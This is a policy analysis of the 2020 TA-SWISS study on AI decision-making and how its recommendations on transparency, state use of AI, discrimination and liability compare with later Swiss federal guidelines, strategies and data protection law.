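# The 2020 TA-SWISS recommendations on artificial intelligence and their uptake in Swiss policy

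## The 2020 study and the policy it entered

TA-SWISS is the Swiss foundation that studies the consequences of new technologies for parliament, government and the public. In April 2020 it published *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us", hereafter "the 2020 study"), a book-length assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) by eighteen researchers in Switzerland and Austria (Christen, Mader and colleagues, 2020). The study examined what to expect when AI supports or replaces human decisions in five areas of life, and made seventeen recommendations to lawmakers, authorities, companies and universities.

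After the study was published, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, adopted guidelines on AI for the Confederation in November 2020, and Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in March 2025. Parts of this policy resemble the study's recommendations, but it is hard to establish whether they came from the study, partly because TA-SWISS can only advise and partly because the government had reached several of its own conclusions before the study appeared.

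### An adviser without a vote

Technology assessment has had a place in Swiss federal research law since 1999. In *20 Jahre TA-SWISS*, Bellucci traces the idea further back, to René Longet, then a Social Democratic member of the National Council, and summarises the legislator's brief as examining the opportunities and risks of new technologies. The work began as a trial under the Swiss Science and Technology Council. TA-SWISS has been a centre of excellence within the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences since 1 January 2008, according to *The Swiss Foundation for Technology*, a page by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

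Banks, insurers, think tanks and government offices also try to foresee where technology is going. In its annual report for 2024, TA-SWISS described its own brief as wider, because it considers technology from the point of view of society as a whole. The foundation has no decision-making power. Reflecting on the pandemic in its annual report for 2021, it wrote that scientists owe the public objectivity and transparency, while politicians make the final decision and answer for it.

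A recommendation from TA-SWISS changes the law only if someone with formal powers acts on it. The Federal Council can do so on its own initiative, and members of parliament can submit a motion or a postulate. A motion passed by both chambers obliges the Federal Council to propose a law or take a measure. Through a postulate, either chamber alone can ask the Federal Council to examine a question and report on it. Before a vote on either, the Federal Council states in writing whether it recommends acceptance.

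Once the government has drafted an important law, it opens a consultation, normally of at least three months, in which cantons, parties and interest groups comment. It then revises the draft and sends it to parliament with an explanatory dispatch. The procedure is slow, but it produces many documents, and several of them were natural places to credit the study.

### What the study covered, and what it called an AI decision

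Three institutions produced the study. The Digital Society Initiative of the University of Zurich wrote the chapters on law, consumption, media and public administration, did most of the work on ethics and technology, and handled the final editing. The Technology and Society Laboratory of Empa, the Swiss federal institute for materials testing and research, covered education and research. The Institute of Technology Assessment of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna wrote on work and on the international ethics debate. The study came out on 15 April 2020, the same date as *When algorithms decide for us* (2020), Empa's notice about its part in the study.

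Christen and colleagues started from a change in how algorithms enter society. Previously, people defined a problem, wrote a program from the top down to solve it and used it in a bounded setting. With machine learning, large and often poorly understood datasets frame the problem, and training produces an algorithm that is used in overlapping settings. The systems also increasingly collect their own data, so people lose the ability to correct them. The researchers feared that systems used to support decisions would gradually come to automate them, for instance in lending or in the selection of job applicants.

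The study examined this shift in five fields: work; education and research; consumption; media; and public administration and the courts. It covered the next five to ten years and focused mainly on Switzerland. It left out medicine, which was not in the brief from TA-SWISS, and self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which other projects or established debates already covered.

The study also expressly excluded superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people in general and not only at particular tasks, because such discussions rely on speculative assumptions, for example that a superintelligence would be conscious. The example is not strong, since one can worry about a very capable system without supposing that it has experiences. The better reason is the study's forecast that all applications in the near future would remain "applied AI", built for a particular use.

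The definition of an "AI decision" builds on that forecast. If image-recognition software in a car identifies a speed-limit sign, the study calls this an "AI result", and a decision only in a rudimentary sense. Other components detect a slower vehicle ahead or estimate how likely it is to turn right, and the combined system concludes that the car should drive below the limit. Such a conclusion, which a whole system draws and which affects the real world, is an AI decision.

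It depends on human decisions at three levels:

- **Design:** people choose which technologies to combine and how.
- **Strategy:** someone decides to use the system in a given setting, perhaps in place of a human decision-maker.
- **Tactics:** someone settles when and how people check the output. A person may choose among the system's proposals, watch it with a right of veto, work alongside it as part of a group, or audit its decisions at intervals.

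The 2020 TA-SWISS study concluded that a complete separation of AI decisions from human ones was not realistic. There is therefore always someone who can bear the duties in its recommendations, whether a developer, an organisation that deploys the system, or an operator. The study's definition treats an AI system as something that specialists assemble for one context, which is an awkward fit for the general-purpose chatbots that became familiar to the public from late 2022. Humans still make the choices behind these systems, but the people who design a model may now have very little to do with those who put it to use.

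### From survey to recommendation

The team began with a literature review and three to five in-depth interviews in each field, choosing the interviewees by its own judgement. It used these to build detailed questionnaires for an online survey in German, English and French, and invited specialists from several countries. More than 300 people returned valid answers. The team drew possible recommendations from these answers and put them to the experts in a second round, which 111 people completed. It then held two workshops, one in June 2019 with a selection of the respondents and one in August 2019 with members of the project's advisory group. A separate survey of the general population covered people's use of AI as consumers and their ethical views.

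The survey consulted informed people, and its percentages do not represent the opinion of a profession or the country. The second round, which tested the draft recommendations, had just over a third as many participants as the first. The team also worked on the survey with SwissCognitive, a network of companies and others active in AI, which may have tilted the sample towards people already working with the technology.

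However, the argument depends less on the survey than the survey's size suggests. On ethics, Christen and colleagues wrote that the answers set the tone of the recommendations but did not produce them. For example, respondents objected to a wholly negative view of AI, so the authors decided to address opportunities as well as risks. They also used the answers on transparency to decide what to stress. The technical, ethical and legal groundwork in the book's second chapter also fed only partly into the survey and the recommendations. Each recommendation therefore has to be judged by the reasons printed beneath it rather than by how many respondents supported it.

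### The seventeen recommendations

Seven of the recommendations are general and are listed in no order of priority. The study aimed to guard against risks without blocking promising technology. It adds that a lack of rules can also hold innovation back, for instance when fear for jobs makes people reject new technology. Several of the recommendations therefore call for debate, training or practical support rather than new law.

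| No. | Recommendation | Addressees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a technology-neutral approach, field by field, instead of passing a general AI law; review problems regularly and watch developments in the EU | Legislator |
| 2 | Do not treat AI as a data protection problem; find other approaches to discrimination and to risks from non-personal data | Legislator |
| 3 | Hold the state to higher requirements than private users when it exercises official authority over people, who must be able to judge whether it acted lawfully | Public administration, legislator |
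| 4 | Have private users of AI disclose its use in decisions that significantly affect people, and provide transparency on demand, with due protection for business secrets | Regulator, companies and other users of AI |
| 5 | Help consumer groups and similar organisations to check private AI certificates; do not make AI in general subject to market approval | Regulator, companies, consumer organisations |
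| 6 | Teach AI specialists, and those who decide on its use, about legal, ethical and social questions | Universities, institutions of vocational and further training |
| 7 | Promote public dialogue on opportunities and risks, and step up research where the risks are unclear | Confederation, researchers, companies, civil society |

The study's most distinctive proposal is "transparency on demand", in Recommendation 4. Users of AI would disclose, on request, the information that outsiders such as consumer groups need to check for harm, even where data protection law does not require disclosure.

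The other ten recommendations come in pairs, one pair for each field:

- **Work (A):** a public debate on adapting to economic change, and a say for employees when companies monitor them with AI.
- **Education (B):** guidelines for data on pupils, and research into what people need to learn about AI.
- **Consumption (K):** simple information on the use of AI, and a review of how customers could take their data to another provider.
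- **Media (M):** visible signs of how personalisation selects content, and a wider debate on fake news, together with better detection of manipulation campaigns by the security authorities.
- **Public administration (V):** criteria for responsible use of AI by the state, and data of sufficient quality.

Recommendations 1 to 5 call on a legislator or regulator, so federal policymakers can follow or ignore them. Recommendation 6 is a matter for universities and training institutions, and guidelines on pupils' data are a matter for the cantons. The absence of these two subjects from federal law would not mean that federal policymakers rejected the study's advice.

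### What the government had concluded by December 2019

Four months before the study came out, an interdepartmental working group on AI submitted a 115-page report to the Federal Council, *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) ("Challenges of artificial intelligence"). All seven federal departments took part, and the report covers seventeen policy areas, from agriculture and energy to justice and security. Christen and colleagues compare its findings with their own in a section of their book.

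By their account, the working group held that the technology-neutral approach to lawmaking had proved itself with AI too, and that the Confederation should go on avoiding rules for particular technologies where it could. The group listed 35 priority fields of action. In nearly all of them it thought that existing bodies and processes could cope, so it saw little additional need for federal action. Only four fields needed something new:

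- **International law:** the foreign ministry was to report by the end of 2020 on whether the many new standards and ethical principles for AI were creating international law, and with what effects on Switzerland.
- **Media and public opinion:** the department responsible for communications was to examine measures against manipulation through AI systems by spring 2021.
- **AI in the administration:** the finance department was to look into a shared contact point, so that each office did not build its own isolated solution.
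- **Strategic guidelines:** the Confederation needed common guidelines for its policy on AI, to be derived from the report.

The 2020 study notes that its Recommendation 1 matches the working group's position on technology-neutral law. It goes further than the working group on the media, and it calls for more than a contact point in public administration. The working group wrote about the tasks of the federal government, while many of the study's recommendations concern companies, schools or civil society.

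### Influence and convergence

Before the study appeared in April 2020, the federal government had already put in writing its preference for technology-neutral law and its plan for the guidelines that the Federal Council adopted that November. Resemblance alone is therefore poor evidence that the study influenced policy.

The two groups also exchanged interim results and draft texts while both were still writing. Ideas may have passed from the researchers to the officials, and some certainly passed the other way. The study cites the working group for the point that intelligent behaviour usually requires a combination of technologies. Both groups were also following the same international debate, including the EU's plans. If they agreed by the spring of 2020, either may have persuaded the other, or each may have reached the same view independently.

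Influence is *documented* when an official text, or someone who helped write it, credits the study. *Convergence* means that policy matches a recommendation without such credit. The test for documented influence will miss some real cases, because an official who took a sentence from an exchanged draft did not have to name its source.

Matches between the study and later policy also vary in how strongly they suggest influence. A later decision against a general AI law would be very weak evidence, because the working group had already backed technology-neutral law in December 2019. A duty to disclose information to consumer groups on request would be stronger evidence, since nothing like it appears in the study's comparison with the working group's report. Even then, a Swiss official could have taken the idea from the EU or the Council of Europe.

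## Rules for the state's own use of AI

The Federal Council can tell its own offices how to use AI without parliament's consent, so this was where it could respond fastest to the 2020 study. It adopted seven guidelines on 25 November 2020, seven months after the study appeared. The guidelines come close to the study's advice on transparency and data quality, but they omit its idea of a public register and do not credit TA-SWISS.

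### Why the state should meet a higher standard

Under Recommendation 3, courts, police and public offices should meet higher requirements than private users whenever their official use of AI affects people in a relevant way. The recommendation is based on the unequal relationship between the state and the people subject to its authority, who cannot switch tax offices the way they can switch banks if they distrust the software. Christen and colleagues argued that these people need enough information to judge whether the state is acting unlawfully, since only then can they appeal when they have reason to.

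Authorities already have to hear people and give reasons for their decisions, but the researchers also wanted the state to disclose whether it uses AI systems, which personal data it uses and how the systems work. They mentioned a public register as one possible place for this information. Recommendation 4 proposes transparency on demand for private users of AI. This would also apply to public bodies by analogy, so a journalist could ask an office for more than a register contained.

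The state would face stricter duties than companies because of its authority, not because its decisions do more harm. A refused mortgage can hurt a family more than a small fine, yet the stricter duties would apply to the fine. This is defensible because a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, while the state needs a legal basis for its acts, and citizens can hardly check for one if they do not know how an office reached its decision. The three disclosures are less useful to a person who wants to know why her own application failed, because a general description of the software cannot explain that. She still depends on the reasons the authority gives in her case.

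### Sorting official uses by risk

Under Recommendation V-1, administrations should draw up criteria for telling risky uses of AI from harmless ones. The criteria should cover the data that go into a system and the legal character of its output. The legal character matters because Swiss administrative law distinguishes practical acts, which do not determine anyone's rights, from legal acts that grant something or impose a burden. The criteria should also draw on experience of where administrative practice already causes many problems.

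Suppose a federal office uses one AI system to translate internal papers and another to help decide benefit claims. The study describes translation as an everyday use that affects people indirectly, if at all, and proposes no additional transparency duties for it.

A benefits office might use software to estimate from an applicant's earnings and medical records whether she meets the conditions, and a case worker might refuse her claim after looking at the estimate. The office has reason to be cautious because the data are sensitive and the refusal burdens the applicant, and it has more reason if courts have often overturned such refusals. Under Recommendation 3, the applicant would be told that software was used in the decision, which of her data it used and how it worked. She could then argue on appeal that it relied on an old payslip or on a criterion with no basis in the law.

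The experts in the study's survey made a similar distinction. 92% supported transparency requirements for software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, compared with 30% for software that translates texts. But the distinction depends on how a product is used, not on the product itself. If the office uses the translation tool on the applicant's foreign medical report, a mistranslation can cause her to lose the benefit, and an office that had classified the tool as harmless would miss this risk.

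V-1 also calls for training decision-makers, including judges, in the particular difficulties of AI recommendations. The study counts excessive deference to machines among the risks. An administration makes many of the important decisions about a system when it buys it, so it needs independent expertise before it invites tenders. Without that expertise, it cannot check whether an offer meets its standards or later explain how the system works. The researchers wanted cantons and communes to have access to such expertise too.

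Under Recommendation V-2, data should be as correct and suitable as possible, and training data should be collected to ethical standards. The researchers proposed binding standards for collecting training data and for cooperation between authorities, along with uniform descriptions of the data. Offices should tell the public which categories of data they use, such as "occupation", and tell each person which personal data about them they use. Someone should also be responsible for data quality, so that offices do not leave it entirely to the IT department. The manufacturer could guarantee the quality, an independent body could certify it, or the people concerned could check their own data, since a benefits applicant, for example, would probably be the first to notice an old payslip.

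### The seven guidelines of November 2020

The Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* follow from the working group's report of December 2019. The economics department prepared them with the department responsible for communications and with the working group itself. The seven are:

1. Put people first: protect dignity, self-determination and fundamental rights, and guard against discrimination.
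2. Provide good conditions for developing and using AI, with technology-neutral regulation.
3. Ensure transparency, traceability and explainability.
4. Define liability clearly, and do not delegate responsibility to machines.
5. Make systems safe, robust and resilient.
6. Help to shape the international governance of AI.
7. Involve all relevant stakeholders, at home and abroad.

Only some of the guidelines concern an office that wants to use AI on a citizen's file. Guidelines 2, 6 and 7 are mostly about economic and foreign policy, so the table compares the study's recommendations for public bodies with the other guidelines.

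| What the study asks for | What the 2020 guidelines contain | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Higher requirements for the state than for private users (3) | No comparison with private users | None |
| People affected can judge whether the state acted lawfully, and appeal (3) | AI-based decisions should be traceable for people affected directly or indirectly; no mention of appeal | Partial |
| Disclose whether AI is in use (3) | AI-based decisions and interaction with AI should be clearly recognisable | Close |
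| Disclose which personal data the state uses (3) | Disclose training and development data "within the framework of legal obligations" | Weak |
| Disclose how the system works (3) | Disclose its functioning and purpose in a responsible and lawful manner | Close |
| Possibly a public register (3) | Nothing | None |
| Grade uses by data, type of act and known problems (V-1) | Impact assessment, monitoring and safeguards where AI is likely to affect fundamental rights | Partial |
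| Build expertise before procurement (V-1) | Nothing on procurement | None |
| Data of sufficient quality (V-2) | Data of sufficient quality, documented, fit for purpose and in line with ethical standards | Close |
| Fix responsibility for data quality (V-2) | Liability for damage, accidents and breaches of law, but nothing specific to data quality | Weak |

The Federal Council went further than the TA-SWISS recommendations on one point, transparency. Its guideline also covers people whom a decision affects indirectly, and it calls for experts to be able to verify how a system operates. The clause on training data adds nothing to what other laws already require, because it calls for disclosure only "within the framework of legal obligations".

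Guideline 4 on accountability consists of two sentences about liability and responsibility. Its nearest counterpart is in the reasoning for Recommendation 4, which Christen and colleagues extended to public bodies. They wanted critical systems built so that people can later establish what caused a malfunction and who was responsible. Unless systems are designed this way, even a clear liability rule may be hard to apply.

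The guidelines address federal agencies and outside bodies that carry out federal tasks. These bodies are meant to use them when writing AI strategies for their sectors, adapting regulations, developing or using AI systems, and taking part in international negotiations. The guidelines do not cover cantons and communes, although the study addressed V-1 and V-2 to all three levels of government. The Federal Council called the text a "general frame of reference" that applies to varying degrees depending on context. Some clauses use the word "must", but the text sets no penalties, names no supervisor and gives outsiders no way to complain.

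A footnote lists the outside work the guidelines draw on: the OECD's principles on AI, a Council of Europe recommendation on algorithmic systems, the European Commission's white paper on AI, and the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group. The guidelines do not mention TA-SWISS or its study in the text, footnotes or annexes. The study dates from April 2020, the same month as the Council of Europe recommendation, so timing does not explain the omission.

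The passage on data quality is the most likely to have been borrowed from TA-SWISS. Like V-2, it combines sufficient quality, suitability for the purpose, ethical standards, documentation and exchange between systems. However, these ideas are common in data policy and the passage doesn't credit TA-SWISS, so even this counts only as convergence.

### OFCOM's review and the missing sequel

*Monitoring of the "Artificial Intelligence" Guidelines for the Confederation* (2022), by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), is the first review of how officials use the guidelines. OFCOM ran an online survey in the third quarter of 2022 and published the results on 9 December. It invited all federal employees who work on AI to take part and asked agencies for a single consolidated answer where possible. Of the fifty responses, fourteen were consolidated answers from agencies.

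Most respondents knew the guidelines, but only about half actively used them. OFCOM attributed this to the small number of AI projects, many of them at an early stage, and found no fault with the text. The vast majority of those directly involved with AI applied the guidelines, most often the one on transparency.

One of its examples is close to the benefits case. Officials were considering AI for an expert system that would determine whether a person counts as employed or self-employed under social insurance law. Users would be shown the key criteria, and the compensation office would still make the final decision. This suggests that the guidelines can influence a system's design, though in 2022 the office was still assessing the use of AI.

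OFCOM concluded that the guidelines needed no change. Everyone who used them considered them up to date, which OFCOM attributed partly to their general and abstract wording. This is a weak argument for leaving them unchanged, since a text can stay current by committing nobody to anything specific. OFCOM conceded that the abstraction can make the guidelines hard to apply, and some respondents wanted a checklist or questionnaire for assessing risk. Two years earlier, V-1 had recommended that the administration develop such criteria.

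OFCOM's other reason was that no new international rules requiring an update had been adopted since November 2020. The EU and the Council of Europe were still negotiating theirs. That reason no longer applies, because the EU has since adopted its AI Act and Switzerland has signed the Council of Europe's AI Convention.

OFCOM also did not ask people who had received a decision whether they had understood it or had known that AI was involved. More responses to the survey would not have filled this gap, because OFCOM put its questions to officials and asked whether the guidelines were useful to them.

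OFCOM promised another evaluation for 2024. Its web page *First evaluation of the guidelines on artificial intelligence*, dated 12 February 2025, still described that evaluation as "planned for 2024" and reported no result. The guidelines remain in use. *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 overview page by the Federal Chancellery, the government's staff office, lists them among the standards already in place.

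### The project list and the Chancellery's strategy

In 2022 the Confederation set up a Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence, which keeps a list of AI projects in the federal administration. According to OFCOM, the list is meant to provide transparency and support the exchange of experience. The 2022 list shows that offices used AI mainly to work more efficiently, for instance to recognise text and images, detect fraud or run chatbots, and less often as a basis for decisions. MeteoSwiss was automating its pollen monitoring, and the Federal Statistical Office was using AI to detect changes in land use. Neither project involves much official authority over individuals, but fraud detection may, depending on what an office does with a suspicious result.

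The network had no legal basis of its own until 1 February 2026, when the Federal Council's *Verordnung über die digitalen Dienste und die digitale Transformation in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) amended the Digitalisation Ordinance. The new Article 32a names the members, including the federal offices for justice, statistics, cybersecurity and communications. The network's contact point moved from the Statistical Office to the Chancellery on the same date. The Federal Council's press release *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) gives the Chancellery's responsibility for AI strategy as the reason for the move.

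The Federal Chancellery's delegate for digital transformation approved its strategy for AI in the federal administration, *Strategie Einsatz von KI-Systemen in der Bundesverwaltung*, on 17 March 2025. The strategy covers all AI systems in the federal administration and has twelve goals in three fields: building skills, earning trust and raising efficiency. One of its principles is that responsibilities must be clear throughout a system's life. The responsible offices are to answer for the system's effects and, if necessary, give an account of them. This is more specific than Guideline 4 because it makes an identifiable office responsible from planning to shutdown.

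The document is inconsistent on transparency. The Chancellery wrote that one expected benefit was that the public, business and civil society would learn which AI systems the administration uses and how it controls them. Yet the goals that officials discussed while drafting, listed in an annex, included a comprehensive overview of all AI systems in use or planned, except where it would seriously hinder an office's legal task, and the responsible bodies did not give this goal priority. They also left out a goal on procurement rules that would favour systems in line with the strategy's principles, although V-1 had treated procurement as the stage where the basic choices are made. Both goals remain in a backlog for possible later use.

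The administration is also preparing for more consequential uses. One of the twelve goals is to create the legal, technical and organisational basis for partly or fully automating steps in official procedures. The Chancellery gives the example of first-instance rulings, which are the decisions Recommendation 3 addresses.

The Federal Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie* (implementation plan) contains eight measures, including a handbook that will cover procurement and ethics, and a report by the Chancellery's legal service on automating administrative processes. Another measure uses the network's project database as the starting point for an "AI marketplace", where offices can find reusable software. This may save money, but it would be of little use to an applicant who wants to know what an office did with her file. The plan excludes AI systems that are critical to army operations.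 The Federal Council took note of the plan on 12 December 2025 and postponed the decision on funding until spring 2026.

### A list without a duty to register

None of these instruments creates a binding public register. The guidelines do not mention one, the Chancellery did not prioritise even a complete overview, and Article 32a regulates membership of the network but does not oblige any office to report or publish a system. In 2026 the network still offers an overview of AI projects, which serves part of the purpose described in the study, but offices may use systems that it does not list.

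On 28 September 2022, Min Li Marti, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, asked the government roughly what share of the systems in use the federal list covered and when the list would be complete. Slides published by HKB, the Bern Academy of the Arts, reproduce her parliamentary question and mark it as dealt with. Such a question gets an answer but, unlike a motion, cannot oblige the government to act.

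Two more recent proposals in parliament concern data quality and reuse, and are closer to V-2 than to a register. According to Swico, the trade association of the digital industry, parliament sent the Federal Council a postulate by Christ on strengthening trustworthy AI through high-quality data. A motion by Michel to make federal data reusable as a basis for trustworthy AI went to committee. Nothing in Swico's summary connects either proposal with the study, so they are not evidence of its influence.

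In Germany, AlgorithmWatch (2025), which campaigns on automated decision-making, called a comprehensive and mandatory register the central building block for a public administration that increasingly relies on AI. It argued that people can trace and check official systems only if they know about them. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database, but it covers only certain high-risk systems, and AlgorithmWatch considers it weak. Officials can object to a complete register on the grounds that some offices must protect sensitive work, as several authorities do in fraud or security cases. The exception in the Chancellery's shelved goal would have largely met this objection.

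### What remains for the person affected

One respondent within the administration told OFCOM that the guidelines had no binding element and no sanctions for offices that ignored them, and that adding these could make the guidelines more useful. OFCOM recorded the comment but did not change the text. It proposed further discussion of how to apply the guidelines, including in the competence network.

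The Federal Council's substantive reply is in the guidelines' second annex, which sets out the existing law that applies to AI. Fundamental rights and the bans on discrimination bind the state whatever technology it uses. Federal agencies need a legal basis to process personal data, and a formal one for sensitive data, for profiling, or where the processing could seriously affect fundamental rights. The revised Data Protection Act, in force since September 2023, also requires federal agencies to label automated individual decisions as such. The person affected can generally state their view and request human review, but not where the law lets the authority decide without hearing them first.

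The applicant in the benefits case does have a remedy, since she can contest the refusal whether or not anyone followed the guidelines. But the duty to mark a decision as automated applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a human signed hers. She may therefore go to court without knowing that software had assessed her claim, and so without raising the relevant objection. Under the guidelines, the office should make its use of AI recognisable, but they give her no way to enforce this.

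New legislation may close the gap. The Federal Chancellery expects a bill to implement the AI Convention, with measures on transparency and supervision, to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026. It acknowledges in its implementation plan that unless the administration turns the principles into concrete instructions, its IT rules will remain vague about AI until the convention becomes national law, with unclear responsibilities and inconsistent risk assessments.

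## Transparency, accountability and discrimination in private decisions

Recommendations 2, 4 and 5 of the 2020 study deal with private decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A benefits office has to give reasons for refusing a claim, and the constitution forbids it to discriminate. A bank is much freer, although its refusal may matter just as much to the applicant. Switzerland has since brought a rule on automated individual decisions into force, but it keeps the limit that the study criticised in the draft. Later reformers have taken up the study's concern about discrimination but largely dropped its idea of transparency on demand.

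### Notices, explanations and outside checks

In the study, "transparency" can mean that a company tells people it uses AI, explains how a system reached a particular decision, or offers outsiders transparency on demand.

Christen and colleagues surveyed experts on seven uses of AI, asking whether the people affected should be informed and how well the provider should understand its own system.

| Use of AI | Inform those affected | Provider should be able to explain the individual result |
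|---|---|---|
| Assessing employees' health | 96% | 82% |
| Predicting whether offenders will reoffend | 92% | 85% |
| Rating bank customers' credit | 85% | 66% |
| Predicting who will drop out of university | 72% | 48% |
| Searching for tax evaders | 63% | 62% |
| Personalising prices | 62% | 45% |
| Translating texts | 30% | 22% |

Support was high wherever a system is used to judge people. But the right-hand column shows what experts thought a provider should know, and that question did not cover whether the provider should pass the explanation on. Neither question covered transparency on demand, so the case for it depends on the study's reasoning.

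Recommendation 4 asks companies for notices, but Christen and colleagues put limited weight on them, because people differ in how much they know about AI and too much information often has the opposite of the intended effect. They wanted companies to concentrate on answering questions from those who can interpret the answers, such as consumer organisations, journalists and researchers. A company would then need internal controls to have answers ready. These controls might be the most useful effect of the proposal, since a bank that expects questions about how its model treats foreign applicants has a reason to find out first.

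Information overload is a good argument against long notices, but a weak one against a single sentence telling an applicant that software scored her. The study's own advice on consumption also goes beyond transparency on demand. Under Recommendation K-1, customers should easily see whether a company personalises its prices, advertising or content, and find out within about three clicks who collects which data and why. Overload is partly a problem of design, because companies can start with pictograms, then offer short texts and finally the full privacy statement, as the researchers suggested.

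*Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), a later legal opinion by Nadja Braun Binder, Florent Thouvenin and colleagues, gives a better reason to involve outsiders. Braun Binder and Thouvenin, both law professors, also co-wrote the 2020 study. They point out that AI systems seldom use a person's sex or origin directly. Instead, the systems rely on proxies, which are neutral features, such as an address, that stand in for a protected one. Usually nobody can see which features count, so discrimination can be detected only by comparing a large enough number of cases or by testing the system with invented applications. A single refused applicant cannot do either, but a consumer group with access to the system could.

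### Who may ask, and what a company may keep back

Recommendation 4 gives examples of who might make a request but no criterion for who qualifies. An established consumer organisation clearly would, but a competitor or a law firm looking for clients might also claim to be acting in the public interest. Legislators could limit the right to recognised bodies, much as the Gender Equality Act lets equality organisations sue in their own name under certain conditions.

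The recommendation is addressed to "the regulator" as well as to companies, but it does not specify an enforcement authority, deadline or penalty. If a bank ignored a consumer group's request, the group would have no obvious place to complain.

The hardest dispute would be over business secrets, which the study recommends protecting "appropriately" without specifying who decides what is appropriate. A bank would probably claim that the weights in its scoring model are secret, and it might be right. But outsiders can check a good deal without knowing the weights. In its discussion of certificates, the study lists other useful information: which data a system uses and for what purpose, how often it errs, how its outputs vary with its inputs, and whether bias is likely. A bank could publish error rates for different groups, or let a consumer organisation submit invented applications, without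 revealing its formula.

Recommendation A-2, on monitoring at work, avoids most of these difficulties. Employees should have a say when their company uses AI to monitor them, and labour inspectorates should have the means to check that companies obey the law. The proposal builds on existing participation rights and on Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Labour Act, which governs the surveillance of employees, so it is clear who may object and which authority can step in. Christen and colleagues mainly wanted these existing rights enforced, with unions and staff representatives involved.

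In *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), AlgorithmWatch's Swiss organisation called for stronger rights to information and participation when employers use algorithms, and for better protection of gig workers. It added that employers must not use consultation to shift responsibility onto their staff.

The same paper contains the later proposal closest to transparency on demand. AlgorithmWatch wants the law to oblige online platforms to open their data to researchers, civil society organisations and journalists for research in the public interest. These are nearly the same groups as in the study. But the proposal covers only platforms, so it would not help anyone examine a bank or an insurer. AlgorithmWatch also does not link it to the study, so it counts as convergence.

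### Tracing a failure afterwards

The study's demand that failures in critical systems be traceable applies to companies as well as the state. Traceability would help courts settle liability and engineers prevent the same failure from happening again. In practice, an operator would have to record which version of the system was running, what data it received, what it produced and who acted on the result.

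The survey used a hypothetical case to study responsibility, in which the head of a skin clinic buys software trained on more than 400,000 images to diagnose skin cancer. The software and the clinic's dermatologist are each right 95% of the time. Either the software or the dermatologist then makes a wrong diagnosis, with grave consequences for a patient. Respondents saw one of these two versions, chosen at random, and rated how much moral responsibility each party bore, including the head of the clinic and the people who had programmed and trained the software.

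When the software was wrong, the experts put most of the blame on the person who had decided to use it. The separate survey of the general population found the same in this case and in two others, about selecting job applicants and deleting fake news. The public also tended to blame the software and its makers more than the experts did.

This supports the study's decision to place duties on whoever deploys a system, but it doesn't free developers of responsibility. In the second round of the expert survey, 73% agreed that AI only gives recommendations and that the user alone is morally responsible for the decision. Yet 70% disagreed that developers bear no responsibility when a user has trained their system on inadequate data. At least four in ten respondents must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. If even specialists are this inconsistent about who is responsible, courts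 will need good records of what happened.

Moral blame also does not reliably indicate who must pay compensation. According to the study, the Product Liability Act makes manufacturers liable for injuries, and for damage above 900 francs to things in private use, but not for purely financial losses. A loan applicant who lost a house purchase because of a faulty model would therefore have no claim under the Act. The patient might have one, although lawyers disagreed on whether software alone counts as a product.

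Four of the study's authors returned to liability in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Digital Society Initiative position paper with sixteen authors. The paper notes that it is difficult to prove an operator was at fault. It opposes strict liability for all operators, which would make them pay without proof of fault, but recommends that lawmakers consider it for particular sectors and update the Product Liability Act.

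### Certificates instead of general approval

Under Recommendation 5, a company should not need official approval for a product merely because it contains AI. Cars and drones may need approval because they can injure people, whatever technology they use. An AI product that needs approval should meet the same criteria as any other, even if its workings are harder to test.

For other uses, the researchers preferred voluntary certificates developed by private bodies. Public buyers, for instance in education, could encourage these by asking for them in tenders. Competition law already allows action against misleading certificates, but consumer organisations often lack the money and expertise to check them. The researchers therefore wanted the state to support these organisations.

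A consumer group that doubts a "fair lending" label needs information about the certified system as well as money, so Recommendation 5 depends on Recommendation 4. Because the study bases the need for approval on physical danger, a bank could start using a biased lending model that no one outside the bank has examined.

The 2021 position paper was more open to official approval. It suggested examining new procedures for risky products such as care robots and toys, and considered approval for predictive tools in sensitive areas such as law enforcement. It presented certification as an option for less risky products.

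### A refused loan under the Data Protection Act

Recommendation 2 warns the legislator against treating AI as a data protection problem. Data protection law governs how organisations process personal data but, according to Christen and colleagues, largely does not address the consequences. A bank can collect an applicant's data lawfully, tell her the purpose and store everything securely, yet still use a model that gives her a lower score because of the district she lives in. The law also does not apply to systems that use no personal data, although these can cause harm too.

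The researchers were especially sceptical of Article 19 of the draft revised Data Protection Act, which dealt with automated individual decisions. The article covered only decisions in which no human had assessed the facts or made the choice, and they expected such cases to be fairly rare. They also objected that a company would have to disclose that a decision was automated, but not whether it had used AI or what kind.

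The provision became Article 21 of the revised Act, and both objections still apply. The article covers only fully automated decisions, the limit that left the benefits applicant uninformed. Braun Binder and colleagues explain that it makes no difference whether the software learns from data or follows fixed rules. Legal scholars count human involvement only if the person has the expertise and the authority to change the outcome, so a bank cannot avoid Article 21 by having an employee click "confirm".

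Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a low score based on her income, address and payment history. A clerk who understands the score and may depart from it considers the file and refuses the loan. Article 21 does not apply, so the bank need not tell the applicant that a model scored her, and she has no right under that article to state her view or have another person review the refusal. The special right in Article 25 to learn the logic behind a decision does not apply either. She can still ask the bank for the data it holds on her, and might discover a debt that she paid long ago, but she would not find out how much her address had counted against her.

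If the clerk had no power to overrule the model, Article 21 would apply, but the applicant might receive the same letter, so she cannot tell which rules the bank should have followed. Even a clerk who has that power may rarely use it, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. The review would then still be legally genuine, even though the score decides most cases.

Under Recommendation 4, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it had used AI, because the study mentions lending among the decisions that matter to people and the recommendation covers software that merely supports a decision. A consumer group could also ask how often the model led to refusals in different districts. But the recommendation gives the applicant no right to an explanation of her own refusal, even though two-thirds of the experts thought a lender should be able to provide one.

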